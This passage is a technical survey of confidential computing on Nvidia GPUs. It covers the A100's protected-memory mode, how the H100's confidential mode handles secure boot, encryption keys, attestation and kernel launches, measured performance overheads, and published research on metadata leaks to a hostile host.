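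*Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a joint Nvidia and Microsoft talk, suggests why the code was exposed. It shows a "secure work launch" path in the H100 that delivers commands and GPU kernels encrypted. Its diagram of the A100 shows only "work launch", so the A100's commands and code probably reached it through the host unencrypted, as on an ordinary GPU.

Microsoft says that APM allowed only authenticated and encrypted traffic to and from the protected region. This is consistent with the lack of integrity for data, because authentication can detect changes to a matrix on its way to the GPU but cannot stop a tampered GPU kernel from overwriting the matrix after it arrives.

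The lack of integrity could also weaken confidentiality. A malicious GPU kernel inside the enclave could read the customer's data. It could not write the data out, but it could vary its running time depending on what it read, and the host could slowly recover the data by timing the kernel. This attack follows from the design as described, but nobody appears to have demonstrated it on an A100.

Partial protection would still have been useful to some customers. For example, a hospital that runs public code on private patient records does not need to hide the code. APM could in principle also keep a model's trained weights secret, because a GPU treats them as data. But APM could not give customers proof that their results were correct.

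### The Azure preview

Microsoft opened sign-up for the private preview on 22 March 2022 in *Azure confidential computing with NVIDIA GPUs for trustworthy AI* (2022). The preview offered virtual machines with up to four A100 GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud report that it was still running a year later and had drawn strong interest from companies and research groups, along with feedback about its known limitations.

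One limitation was on the CPU side, where the research account of APM has the driver running inside a CPU TEE but the preview used what Azure calls a Trusted Launch virtual machine. Trusted Launch checks that the machine starts with approved software and records the process in a virtual security chip. Unlike a CVM, it does not encrypt the machine's memory against the hypervisor. The driver had to hold the session key and the unencrypted data in that memory, so a malicious cloud operator could in principle have read them there, before the GPU's protection began.

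The preview let customers try the software and protected their data on the PCIe bus and inside the GPU, but it left the operator in the trusted computing base. Graviton and HIX had both aimed to remove the operator, and so did the H100, which Nvidia paired with CVMs.

### Two accounts of the A100's root of trust

Microsoft and Nvidia describe the A100's root of trust differently. According to Microsoft, the GPU has a hardware root of trust, and Nvidia gives it a unique identity and a certificate during manufacturing. When the GPU starts up, the root of trust performs a measured boot, hashing the firmware, including that of SEC2 and other microcontrollers. SEC2 then puts these hashes in a report and signs it with a fresh key that the device's permanent key endorses.

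NVIDIA's 2023 post about the H100 lists the on-die root of trust and measured boot as new in Hopper, the generation after Ampere. *Unlocking the potential of Privacy-Preserving AI with Azure Confidential Computing* (antdl, 2023), written for Microsoft, attributes measured boot in the H100 to two new microcontrollers.

In Nvidia's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nertney (2023) says that Ampere systems added an external microcontroller to check whether the GPU's firmware was still valid or had been revoked. In Hopper, a root of trust on the GPU chip took over verifying the firmware. Microsoft says that the A100 "includes" a hardware root of trust but doesn't specify that it is on the chip, so the two companies may not disagree about where it was.

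Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud also label a set of fuses in the A100 "EK", the usual abbreviation for an endorsement key. The label fits Microsoft's account of a permanent identity in each GPU. But on the same slide they describe the A100's attestation as "partial", while in the talk they list measured boot among Hopper's security features.

The A100 most likely had a permanent key and could sign a report about some of its firmware, whereas the H100 extended the measurements and began the chain of checks on the chip. That would explain why Microsoft described measured boot in 2022 and Nvidia called it new in 2023. This is an inference, because neither company has explained which parts of the A100's firmware the measurements covered. Customers who relied on the A100's attestation report would have needed to know this, because an attacker could hide in any firmware the report left out.

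Nvidia kept SEC2 after the change. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later study of the H100's design, uses Nvidia's patents to describe SEC2's new functions, which include setting up and wiping the protected memory.

### Two claims to be first

Vaswani and colleagues call their prototype "the first AI accelerator to support confidential computing". Nvidia calls the H100 the first GPU to do so, both in its 2023 post and in *Now in General Availability*, which is about Azure's later H100 service. The claims are compatible because Graphcore's IPU is an AI accelerator but not a GPU.

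Graphcore's board dates from May 2020, almost two years before Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 and three years before customers could try the H100's confidential mode. But *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) first made Graphcore's claim public in May 2022, two months after the H100's announcement, so someone who followed only public announcements could have thought that Nvidia was ahead.

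Graphcore had working security hardware on a development board, but its prototype did not check the program's hash and left keys exposed on the circuit board. Nvidia sold the H100 as a product and released software for its confidential mode. At least among the designs covered here, Graphcore has the better claim to the first accelerator silicon designed for trusted execution, and Nvidia to the first accelerator sold with a full confidential mode.

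The A100 complicates Nvidia's claim more than the GC200 does, because it is a GPU and its preview came more than a year before the H100's software. Microsoft's announcement originally promised "confidential computing support in Ampere A100 GPUs", as quoted in Computing's *Microsoft and Nvidia to bring end-to-end protected GPUs to Azure* in March 2022. Microsoft has since changed this to "support for Ampere Protected Memory (APM)" and describes the collaboration as a first step.

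The newer wording is more accurate. Nvidia had chosen the name APM to keep people from confusing the feature with full confidential computing. A TEE has to protect both confidentiality and integrity, and APM did not protect the integrity of code or data. By that standard the A100 was not a confidential GPU, and Nvidia's claim for the H100 holds.

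## 2022 to 2024: How the H100's confidential computing mode works

The A100's partial mode (APM) kept a customer's data secret but let the host tamper with the computation. The H100, the first GPU in Nvidia's Hopper generation, has a mode that protects both data and code. This mode works only with a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on the host's CPU. The customer's application, the CUDA libraries and the GPU driver run inside the CVM, and the hypervisor assigns a whole GPU to it. Other virtual machines on the same server can use other GPUs, with the mode on or off.

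A session begins when the host switches the mode on and ends when the GPU wipes itself for the next customer. Three microcontrollers on the H100 chip control most of it:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that starts after it.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) initializes the GPU, manages its resources and answers the driver's requests.
- SEC2, which handled all protected transfers on the A100, now checks and decrypts certain commands and wipes memory that the customer has freed.

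Nvidia has published little about how these parts work together. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the design by adding monitoring code to Nvidia's open-source drivers on an H100 server, intercepting calls from the closed CUDA libraries, and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. They could not observe the firmware inside the GPU, so their account of what happens on the chip is partly inference.

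### Setting the mode and wiping the GPU

The host chooses the GPU's mode, although the customer does not trust the host. It writes the setting to a small permanent memory on the GPU board, either over PCIe or through the baseboard management controller, a separate computer for maintaining the server remotely. The change takes effect only after a reset. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, calls such a setting a "knob" with two values, an active one for the current boot and a persistent one for later boots.

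A hostile host could leave the protection off and tell the customer it was on. The GPU's attestation report therefore records the mode, and the customer can check it before sending any data.

Besides on and off, confidential computing has a third mode, DevTools, for developers who need to measure their programs' performance. Nvidia's descriptions of it conflict. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud state that the driver follows the same steps as in the full mode but the protections are off, and NVIDIA also describes them as disabled. Nertney writes that encryption stays on and that only the performance counters become available. The accounts would be consistent if the driver still encrypted its traffic while the GPU's firewalls were down. Either way, a customer with real secrets should use the attestation report to reject a GPU in DevTools mode.

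When the GPU resets, it locks its memory. Its firmware then overwrites the memory, clears the registers and on-chip stores, and erases all session keys. The firmware sets up the firewalls and switches on the PCIe connection only after this wipe. If the host could connect earlier, it could restart the GPU in the middle of a job and read the last customer's data. The firmware wipes the GPU whatever the old and new modes are, so a host cannot recover the data by turning confidential mode off and resetting the GPU.

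### Secure boot and measured boot

FSP starts running from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power. Some H100 boards also carry an external security chip, Microchip's CEC1736. In a 2024 thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, an Nvidia engineer says the external chip checks FSP's firmware first, then FSP's read-only code checks it again.

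The engineer considers the external chip more fundamental than the root of trust Nvidia advertises on the GPU chip, because the external chip starts first and controls the flash memory that holds the firmware. On boards with both, an attacker would have to defeat two checks to load false firmware into FSP.

GSP's firmware comes with the driver, which makes it easy to update. Loading it takes four steps:

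1. The driver in the CVM places two signed files in unprotected host memory. One is a small loader and the other is GSP's main firmware.
2. The driver sends FSP a message containing the loader's address, its hash, a signature and a public key.
3. FSP copies the loader, checks its signature and lets it run.
4. The loader copies the main firmware into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.

The host can alter the files while they are in unprotected memory, but a changed file will fail its check. FSP and the loader each make their own copy of a file before checking it, so the host cannot replace the file after the check and before it runs. FSP must also have some way to verify that the public key is Nvidia's, since the key arrives in the same message as the signature and an attacker could otherwise supply their own key and a signature that matches it. The Linux kernel documentation does not explain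 how FSP verifies the key.

On Ampere GPUs, the driver had to guide SEC2 and GSP through several stages to reach the same point. On Hopper, the driver only has to exchange messages with FSP once, and SEC2 has no role in starting GSP. According to the engineer on the forum, SEC2 comes after GSP in the chain of trust. Gu and colleagues could not determine how GSP checks SEC2's firmware, because the check happens entirely inside the chip.

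These checks make up secure boot, which stops the GPU from running firmware that Nvidia has not signed. But an old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so measured boot records hashes of the firmware and important settings in special registers as the GPU starts. Firmware can add to this record but cannot overwrite it.

### Walls around the protected memory

Before the driver connects, the GPU's firmware sets aside most of the GPU's memory (90% in an example from Gu and colleagues) as the compute protected region (CPR). One hardware firewall blocks access to the CPR over PCIe, and another blocks access over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. The PCIe firewall also blocks the driver in the customer's own CVM, so the driver has to send everything through encrypted channels.

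The host can still access the rest of the GPU's memory. The driver and the GPU use it for encrypted commands and for encrypted data moving between GPUs.

The host could also attack through the GPU's control registers, which it normally reads and writes using a 16 MB range of addresses called BAR0. In confidential mode, a new hardware feature in Hopper called the BAR0 decoupler hides most of these registers and leaves the few that the host needs for tasks such as resetting the GPU. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the range. With confidential mode off, 7.94% returned a value other than zero or an error code, compared with 0.02% (1,042 positions) with it on. Nvidia has not published what those remaining registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether all of them are harmless.

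The GPU also restricts maintenance connections, which bypass PCIe. It limits the baseboard management controller to general information about the card's health and disables JTAG, an interface engineers use to debug chips.

Inside the GPU, the compute engines can read and write only the CPR. If a GPU kernel tries to write a customer's matrix to host memory, the hardware raises a fault. The idea comes from the film protection that Nvidia had adapted for APM. Of the H100 engines available to ordinary programs, only the copy engines can move data across the border of the CPR. Their hardware uses AES-GCM with a 256-bit key to encrypt everything they take out, and it decrypts and checks everything they bring in. Malicious code in a GPU kernel therefore cannot copy the matrix to the host in readable form.

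Confidential mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters, which record how heavily a program uses different parts of the chip and could reveal what the program is doing.

### One exchange, 44 keys

The driver and GSP set up their encrypted session with SPDM, the standard protocol that the A100 also used, and agree on a master secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Gu and colleagues say in one passage that this exchange happens before GSP's main firmware starts and in another that it happens after, so the order is uncertain.

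The driver and the GPU then derive 44 keys from the master secret:

| Part of the GPU | Keys | What the keys protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | The driver's requests and GSP's replies, small memory transfers, and reports of memory faults |
| SEC2 | 6 | Commands that set up secure channels or wipe memory, and data sent to SEC2 |
| Copy engines | 32 | Data moving between the CVM and the GPU |

Each of the eight copy engines has four keys. Two are for the operating system's drivers and two for the CUDA library inside an application. Within each pair, one key protects data going to the GPU and the other data coming back.

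The session lasts only as long as the driver stays loaded. If the driver exits, the keys are lost, and the GPU will not open another session until it has reset and wiped its memory. This stops a second driver from taking over a GPU that still holds a customer's data. Nvidia's Linux driver normally shuts the GPU down when no program is using it, so developers have to run a small background program to keep the driver loaded.

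### Checking that the GPU is genuine

The GPU will not run CUDA programs until software in the CVM checks the GPU's attestation report and marks the GPU as ready.

The check begins with a private identity key that Nvidia burns into the fuses of each H100 during manufacturing. According to Nertney, Nvidia keeps the matching public key but destroys every other copy of the private one. At each full reset, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a separate attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. It uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

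A program called a verifier examines the evidence:

1. It generates a random number of at least 128 bits, and the GPU includes this number in its report. A host therefore cannot answer with an old report.
2. It collects a chain of five certificates. They lead from the attestation key through the GPU's identity and two intermediate certificates to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver might supply a false one.
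3. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It checks the signature on the report, which contains up to 64 measurements and identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's startup firmware).
5. It downloads Nvidia's reference measurements for those versions and checks the signatures on them. The driver and the VBIOS have separate reference files because Nvidia releases them separately.
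6. It compares the GPU's measurements with the reference values. If any of them differ, the check fails.

The driver fetches the report over the encrypted SPDM session, and SPDM authenticates the device at the other end. If a hostile host attached a fake device to the CVM and tried to pass off a report from a genuine H100 in another machine, the fake would have to authenticate as the genuine GPU, which only that GPU can do.

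Besides firmware, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list measurements of fuses that control debugging, the state of the PCIe firewall, the security mode of individual engines and settings that the driver makes later. Some of these values can change after startup, and the customer can request a fresh report at any time.

### Local and remote verifiers

Nvidia offers two kinds of verifier. The local one is an open-source program that runs inside the CVM. By default, it lets applications use the GPU only after every check has passed. It still contacts Nvidia for reference measurements and information about revoked certificates. Nertney promises an option for machines with no outside connection, but warns that their revocation data may be out of date.

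The remote verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, does the same comparison on Nvidia's servers and returns a signed token with the result. The customer's software checks the signature and then applies its own rules, which could, for example, reject a driver older than a certain version even if Nvidia still accepts it. The service can also apply rules that allow particular mismatches, so a customer who relies on the result needs to know which rules it applied.

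The service stores each random number for 24 hours to stop an attacker from submitting the same evidence twice. In the design that Nertney describes, however, each server instance keeps its own list in memory. The service would therefore miss a repeated request that reached a different instance, and the customer would have to rely on the token's expiry time and check the random number herself.

A local verifier runs in the same CVM it is meant to protect, so the customer must trust that copy of the program. A remote verifier can prove its identity before the CVM sends it any evidence, and a single remote service can handle many kinds of GPU. Either way, the customer relies on Nvidia for the device key, the firmware, the reference measurements and the revocation list.

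### Conflicting accounts of who signs the report

Nvidia's documents differ on which microcontroller signs the attestation report. According to Gu and colleagues, the signer is SEC2 in Nvidia's patents but FSP in the company's 2023 presentation. The applications they cite include Nvidia's *Confidential computing using parallel processors with code and data protection* (2023). In the presentation, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud draw the identity key's fuses beside FSP and omit SEC2 from the diagram.

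Writing for Microsoft, antdl says that FSP and GSP share responsibility for generating reports. The Nvidia engineer on the forum says that one isolated part of GSP's firmware handles the SPDM messages and another signs them.

The engineer's version is probably right for the H100 as sold. It matches the certificates that Gu and colleagues extracted from their GPU, in which the identity certificate corresponds to GSP's read-only startup code. It also fits with the attestation key being derived after GSP's firmware loads. SEC2 signed the reports on the A100, so the patents may describe a design that Nvidia carried over from Ampere and later changed. But Gu and colleagues also report, from the patents, that only SEC2 can read the identity key, which does not fit with GSP signing the reports.

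Gu and colleagues argue that security doesn't depend on which microcontroller can use the signing key, because the customer has to trust all three anyway. This is true for a customer deciding whether to accept a report. But the question matters more to someone working out how an attacker might forge one, since the easiest way would be to find a flaw in that microcontroller.

### What a valid report leaves open

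A valid report shows that a genuine H100 is running firmware and settings that Nvidia approves, but not that the virtual machine using it is confidential. A dishonest operator could attach the GPU to an ordinary virtual machine. The GPU would still pass every check, but the hypervisor could read the customer's matrices in the virtual machine's memory before the driver encrypted them.

The customer therefore needs a second report from the CPU. According to Intel's documentation, its attestation service collects independent evidence from the CVM and the GPU. The service checks the CVM's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service and returns both results in a single token. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and Nvidia, add that customers can set detailed rules for both devices.

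Microsoft planned a different arrangement for Azure, in which software in the CVM can add the GPU's measurements to the startup record in the CVM's virtual security chip. A remote customer can then check a single set of evidence for both the CPU and the GPU.

The GPU's report also omits the customer's own program, since its measurements cover only Nvidia's firmware and the GPU's configuration. The application and its GPU kernels start out in the CVM, so a customer who wants proof that a cloud service is running a particular model has to get it from the CVM's attestation.

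The attestation report covers only part of the GPU's own state. Measuring every register and all of the memory would produce too many values to compare, so Nvidia chose a limited set of registers that matter most for security. An attack that changed something outside that set would not change the report. The approved firmware may also contain bugs even when its hash matches.

### Copying a matrix to the GPU

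Once the verifier has marked the GPU as ready, the customer can send the two matrices she wants to multiply. They begin in the CVM's private memory and reach the GPU in three steps:

1. Nvidia's software in the CVM encrypts a matrix with the key for data going to one of the copy engines. It also computes an authentication tag.
2. It places the encrypted matrix in a bounce buffer, a part of the CVM's memory that the CVM has marked as shared.
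3. The copy engine fetches the contents by DMA, checks the tag and decrypts the matrix into the CPR.

The tag reveals any change the host makes in the bounce buffer. As in Graviton, a counter on each side reveals repeated messages. The H100's counter is AES-GCM's initialization vector, a 96-bit number that advances with every message, so two copies of the same matrix also look different on the bus.

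Several channels can share a copy engine and its keys, but each channel keeps its own count. No two messages encrypted with the same key may use the same count, as with the frame identifiers on Graphcore's GC200. Gu and colleagues do not describe how Nvidia prevents repeats. Nertney mentions only that the software replaces a key before its initialization vectors run out.

The CVM's operating system also has to distinguish shared pages from encrypted ones. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that on Azure, pages below a boundary in the CVM's physical address space are encrypted and pages above it are shared. Linux's standard functions for DMA automatically place their buffers above the boundary. Nvidia's driver also created some buffers by another method, and those needed an explicit instruction to leave them unencrypted. Microsoft changed both Linux and its hypervisor so that a CVM could find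 and configure the GPU.

Programs can also leave the copying to Nvidia's unified virtual memory, which gives the CPU and the GPU a shared set of addresses and moves each page to wherever a program needs it. In confidential mode, this system encrypts each page and sends it through a bounce buffer.

### Launching a GPU kernel

In confidential mode, the GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory and the driver cannot write to the CPR, so commands must be encrypted in transit. But the GPU needs a command to start decrypting, and it must receive that command before decryption begins.

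Gu and colleagues traced Nvidia's solution in the driver for unified virtual memory:

1. The driver sends SEC2 a fixed series of setup commands. They contain no secrets, so the driver signs them without encrypting them. SEC2 checks the signature before it runs them.
2. The setup commands create 16 pairs of channels inside the CPR. In each pair, one channel launches work, and its first instruction is always to decrypt whatever comes next.
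3. When the driver has a job for the GPU, it encrypts the job's commands and a short launcher program, and leaves both in a bounce buffer.
4. The launch channel decrypts the launcher into the CPR. The launcher then decrypts the job's commands and starts them on a copy engine.
5. The second channel in the pair returns the launch channel to its first instruction, ready for the next job.

The copy engines report their progress through small encrypted messages in host memory, which the driver checks repeatedly.

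An application's own GPU kernels probably take a similar route, but a closed-source CUDA library handles them, so the researchers had to infer this. They did observe the library requesting keys for both SEC2 and the copy engines. NVIDIA confirms that its software encrypts and signs all command buffers and GPU kernels before they cross the PCIe bus. The A100's mode apparently lacked this protection.

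When the launch command arrives, the GPU's cores multiply the matrices in the CPR. The code and data are unencrypted at this point, so the cores and memory work at their usual speed. If the GPU kernel tries to access an invalid address, the GSP encrypts a description of the fault and writes it to host memory for the driver.

Nvidia also encrypts the signals and internal data that the driver and the GPU exchange while a program runs. The host can still see when these messages pass, so Nertney's claim that the encryption prevents side-channel attacks on the customer's data is too strong. Hunt and colleagues built Telekine to close this leak, and Nvidia's description of the H100 includes no fixed schedule for this traffic.

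### Returning the result and wiping the GPU

The result takes the same path in reverse. A copy engine encrypts the product of the two matrices with the key for outgoing data and writes it to a bounce buffer. The software in the CVM checks the tag and decrypts the result into private memory.

If the program frees GPU memory while the session continues, the driver has SEC2 overwrite it. Outside confidential computing mode, a copy engine does this job. Nvidia moved it to SEC2 because SEC2 can check signed commands, so the host cannot alter a request to make the GPU wipe the wrong pages or none at all. For large amounts of memory, the driver splits the work into pieces and signs the commands for each one.

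When the customer shuts down the CVM, the driver exits and the GPU locks itself. The firmware wipes the CPR only when the host next resets the GPU, so the matrices may stay in GPU memory for some time after the customer has left. The lock blocks all access until the reset. A host gains nothing by never resetting the GPU, since it cannot use the GPU either. After the reset, the firmware wipes the memory, sets up the firewalls for the mode the host has chosen, and reconnects the GPU to the PCIe bus.

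### Limits at release

The H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory. Like Graviton, it relies on the memory being inside the GPU package. Nvidia's threat model excludes attackers who open the package, and Gu and colleagues judge that such attacks would probably destroy the chip. The threat model also excludes denial of service.

The GPU's protection also depends on the CPU's. Anyone who breaks into the CVM gains full control over the GPU and can read the customer's data without attacking the GPU. The first release of the mode needed an AMD Milan or Genoa processor with SEV-SNP, or an Intel Sapphire Rapids processor with TDX, which Intel had enabled only for selected customers. A cloud company with older processors had to replace its servers before it could offer the mode.

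Nvidia wanted existing CUDA programs to run without changes, and most could. The exceptions arose because a GPU cannot read a CVM's private memory. Programs often use "pinned" host memory, which stays at a fixed physical address so that the GPU can access it directly. In confidential mode, Nvidia's software moves such memory in encrypted pages instead, which is slower. The function cudaHostRegister, which gives the GPU direct access to memory that a program has already allocated, returns an error. Nvidia had to rewrite the few places where its own libraries used this function. All transfers between the CPU and the GPU also became slower, because the CPU could encrypt only about 4 GB per second.

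The first software differed most from the published design in its support for multiple GPUs. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe a CVM with multiple GPUs connected by NVLink. One GPU's copy engine encrypts the data and sends it to unprotected memory on another GPU, whose copy engine decrypts it into the CPR. Programs must copy data explicitly because one GPU cannot read another's protected memory directly. GPUs also cannot transfer data directly to each other over PCIe.

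The first software releases allowed only one confidential GPU per CVM, so a model that needed more than the 80 GB of memory on one H100 could not run entirely under GPU protection. The researchers' server had eight H100s, but they could use only one at a time in their tests.

A later mode, Protected PCIe, gives one CVM several GPUs. Nvidia's release notes describe a configuration with eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them. This mode encrypts data only on the PCIe bus. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia left the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. Customers who use this mode have to trust that nobody has tapped the links inside the server, which the design presented in 2023 would not have required.

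The 2023 presentation also describes dividing one H100 among several customers, each with a CVM and an isolated part of the GPU. Nertney also lists this as a planned use, but warns in a disclaimer that early releases might not support everything in his paper. He recommends that developers use the software only with "representative data and code", not confidential material, until the general release.

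## 2023 to 2026: Measured cost, security findings and later Nvidia GPUs

The H100's confidential mode hardly slows computation, because the GPU's cores work on unencrypted data. Copying data between the CPU and GPU is much slower, because encryption on the CPU limits it to about 4 GB/s, according to Nvidia in 2023. The H100's PCIe bus can in theory carry about 63 GB/s in each direction.

### How slow copying affects a job

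The effect on a whole job depends on how much it computes for each byte it moves:

slowdown = (C + D/Be) / (C + D/Bp)

C is the computing time and D is the amount of data the job moves. Be is the bandwidth with encryption, and Bp is the bandwidth without it.

Copying 20 GB takes 5 seconds with encryption, at 4 GB/s, and 0.4 seconds without it, assuming plain copying runs at 50 GB/s. A job that moves this much data and computes for 1 second therefore takes 6 seconds instead of 1.4, or 4.3 times as long. If the job computes for ten minutes, it takes 605 seconds instead of 600.4, which is less than 1% longer.

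Both jobs take 4.6 seconds longer, much as the two matrix programs on HIX had nearly the same delay as each other. At these speeds, each gigabyte copied adds 0.23 seconds, so the overhead stays below 10% only if the unprotected job runs for more than 2.3 seconds per gigabyte. A job that only copied data would take 12.5 times as long, which is the maximum slowdown under the formula.

The formula assumes that the GPU never computes while data is moving, and that the added delay depends only on the amount of data. In real programs, each operation also adds a fixed delay, which matters more than bandwidth for some programs.

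### Measurements on the H100

In 2025 Yang, Sonji and Jog, in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, compared an ordinary virtual machine with a CVM on the same server, which had Intel processors with TDX and a 94 GB H100. Their results therefore include the overhead of both the CPU's and the GPU's protection.

Copying peaked at 3.03 GB/s in the CVM. Nvidia's software encrypted on only one thread, and one processor core could encrypt 3.36 GB/s with AES-GCM, so encryption explains most of the limit. The researchers had fixed the processor's clock at 2.1 GHz to get stable results, which may be why their peak was below Nvidia's figure of 4 GB/s.

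They also ran the GPU in DevTools mode because they needed its performance counters. Nvidia's documents are inconsistent about whether that mode encrypts data. The low copying speed suggests it does, at least with the driver they used.

Averaged over their benchmark programs, operations in the CVM took this long compared with the ordinary virtual machine:

| Operation | Relative time |
|---|---|
| Running a GPU kernel, with explicit copying | 1.005 |
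| Launching a GPU kernel | 1.42 |
| Waiting between one launch and the next | 1.43 |
| Waiting between a kernel's launch and its start | 2.32 |
| Allocating GPU memory | 5.67 |
| Copying data | 5.80 |
| Freeing GPU memory | 10.54 |

The researchers traced a single launch to see why launches slowed down. In the CVM, the driver had to allocate a bounce buffer and convert private memory to shared memory, steps that involved calls to the hypervisor. The delay matters little if the GPU is still busy with earlier work, but it dominates in programs such as streamcluster, a data-clustering benchmark that launches 1,611 GPU kernels that each do little work.

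Merging several GPU kernels into one reduces the number of launches, but the first launch of any kernel takes much longer than later ones. In a test with constant total computing time, merging everything into a single kernel was not the best choice.

Unified virtual memory, which moves pages between the CPU and the GPU as a program needs them, had the largest slowdown. Even in the ordinary virtual machine, GPU kernels that used it took 5.3 times as long on average as kernels whose data was already in place. In the CVM they took 189 times as long, because they had to wait while the system encrypted each page. Confidential mode handles pinned host memory in the same way, so a program tuned for fast copying can lose that advantage without any change to its code.

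Yang and colleagues also trained six image-recognition networks. Training took 31% longer on average in the CVM with batches of 64 images, but only 6.7% longer with batches of 1,024. The simple formula cannot explain the difference, because the same images cross the bus at either batch size and the GPU does roughly the same arithmetic on them. Most of the improvement must come from having fewer batches, and so fewer launches and small copies.

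Language models move little data while they generate text, so the formula predicts a small slowdown. The researchers ran Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Their figures imply that the CVM generated about 12% less text per second for a single short request and about the same amount for a batch of 128 long ones. The CVM was slightly faster for a batch of eight, so differences of a few percent probably mean little. A version of the model compressed to 4-bit numbers generated about 14% less text per second in the CVM for the single short request.

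These results are broadly in line with a 2024 benchmark of language models on Hopper GPUs, which found an overhead below 7% for most requests and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. The blog post *GPU Confidential Computing* contrasts that benchmark with a 2025 study of training across several GPUs, which found slowdowns of up to about 41 times. In such training, each GPU processes its own share of the data, and the GPUs exchange results at every step. If that exchange runs through encrypted copies, D in the formula grows with every step. A customer therefore can't infer the overhead of training from a benchmark of text generation.

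### Whether software has raised the limit

A server has dozens of processor cores, and several could encrypt different parts of the data at once, so the hardware doesn't fix the limit at 4 GB/s. Yang and colleagues describe work by Tan and others, who changed the encryption library and CUDA's copying functions to do this, and who also overlapped encryption with work on the GPU. Tan and others did this outside Nvidia's confidential mode, and Yang and colleagues considered it unclear how the technique could be built into that mode.

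Another cipher would not help much. The fastest algorithm tested reached 8.9 GB/s, but it only detects tampering and does not hide the data.

Their copying test used a 550-series driver, released well after the mode first came out, and still measured a peak near 3 GB/s. There is no clear evidence that Nvidia's own software has since raised the limit on the H100.

### What the host can still see

Speed is easier to test from outside than security, because much of the mode runs in closed firmware. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, published their first findings in July 2025 and a fuller version at MLSys in 2026. They examined six kinds of traffic between a CVM and an H100, most of them by monitoring Nvidia's open-source drivers. In one case they also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a dishonest operator would.

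That case was the queue through which the driver sends requests to GSP, the microcontroller that manages the GPU. The researchers recorded the requests and decoded them with a list of 1,588 command types from Nvidia's developer kit. The contents of each request were encrypted in the queue, but the headers were readable. An operator can see when the driver sends a request and how many slots it occupies. According to Gu and colleagues, an operator can often identify the type of a request that occupies more than one slot.

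The queue is also easy to find. It comes with a table of memory addresses, and the first entry in the table is the table's own address. An attacker can scan memory one page at a time for a page that begins with its own address.

The host can also write to the queue's position markers. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use this to reorder, repeat or drop requests, but they do not report trying it.

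In a second experiment, they timed 4,394 small transfers between the driver and GSP over the lifetime of one CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so someone watching the queue could tell large transfers from small ones. This is a much coarser leak than the one Hunt and colleagues exploited, which revealed what kind of image a network was processing.

The researchers also wrote a CUDA program that deliberately caused memory faults. The GPU encrypted its reports of these faults, but a register that the host can read changed with each new report. The researchers rated the risk as low because faults are rare.

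SEC2, the security microcontroller, can decrypt messages but not encrypt them, so its signals to the driver travel unprotected. When the driver asks SEC2 to wipe memory, the host can read the signed command and could forge the signal that the wipe is finished. The driver might then reuse memory that still held old data. The harm would probably stay within one customer's CVM, because the GPU serves only one CVM at a time and wipes itself before the next. Newer drivers create a key for encrypting these commands but do not use it yet, so Nvidia may be planning to fix part of this problem.

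The channel that SEC2 uses to set up secure launches has a similar weakness. Its commands are signed, but the pointers to them are exposed, so a host could direct SEC2 to commands supplied by the host. SEC2 should reject these because the signature would be wrong. In the 2025 version, Gu and colleagues classed this as denial of service, which the threat model excludes. In the 2026 version, they say that it exposes information and partly undermines the integrity of execution. Both versions present much the same evidence, and neither demonstrates an attack that makes the GPU run altered commands.

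The researchers learned least about how an application's own data and GPU kernels pass through Nvidia's closed CUDA software, which is the path that matters most to customers. They modified a copy of OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA uses, to see which keys CUDA requested, but they had to infer the rest.

None of the experiments recovered a customer's data or produced a wrong result. Gu and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that the mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". I think that is a fair summary, though nobody outside Nvidia has been able to check the CUDA path in the same detail.

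The researchers recommended that Nvidia encrypt the headers as well as the contents, make the driver's requests take constant time, and publish what the H100's remaining readable registers do. They also reported all their findings to Nvidia's product security team. Neither version of the study mentions a reply or a fix, so customers cannot tell from it which leaks remain in current drivers.

### One GPU or all eight

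Protected PCIe, the mode that gives a CVM several Hopper GPUs, needs at least driver version 570 and CUDA 12.8. As of its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) supports the mode only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs, all of which must go to the same CVM, so a customer whose model needs two GPUs has to take eight.

The unencrypted traffic between the GPUs avoids the slow path through the CPU. Programs may communicate between GPUs only through Nvidia's NCCL library and cannot use Nvidia's profiling tools.

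The mode also cannot replace its encryption keys while a CVM is running, so customers who want new keys have to shut down the CVM and start it again. If the initialization vectors run out, the application crashes. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2023; updated by Nvidia in August 2025) puts the supply at about 2^96, which at a billion messages per second would last longer than the age of the universe. Since the release notes treat exhaustion as a practical problem, the usable supply must be far smaller, presumably because part of each vector is fixed. Heavy use of a single key also makes it somewhat easier to attack.

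### Letting the GPU into private memory

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has hardware for removing the bounce buffer. It relies on two standards. TDISP governs how a CVM accepts a device into its TEE, and IDE encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware. The CPU must also support both, which AMD does through SEV-TIO and Intel through TDX Connect.

A GPU joins a CVM in four steps:

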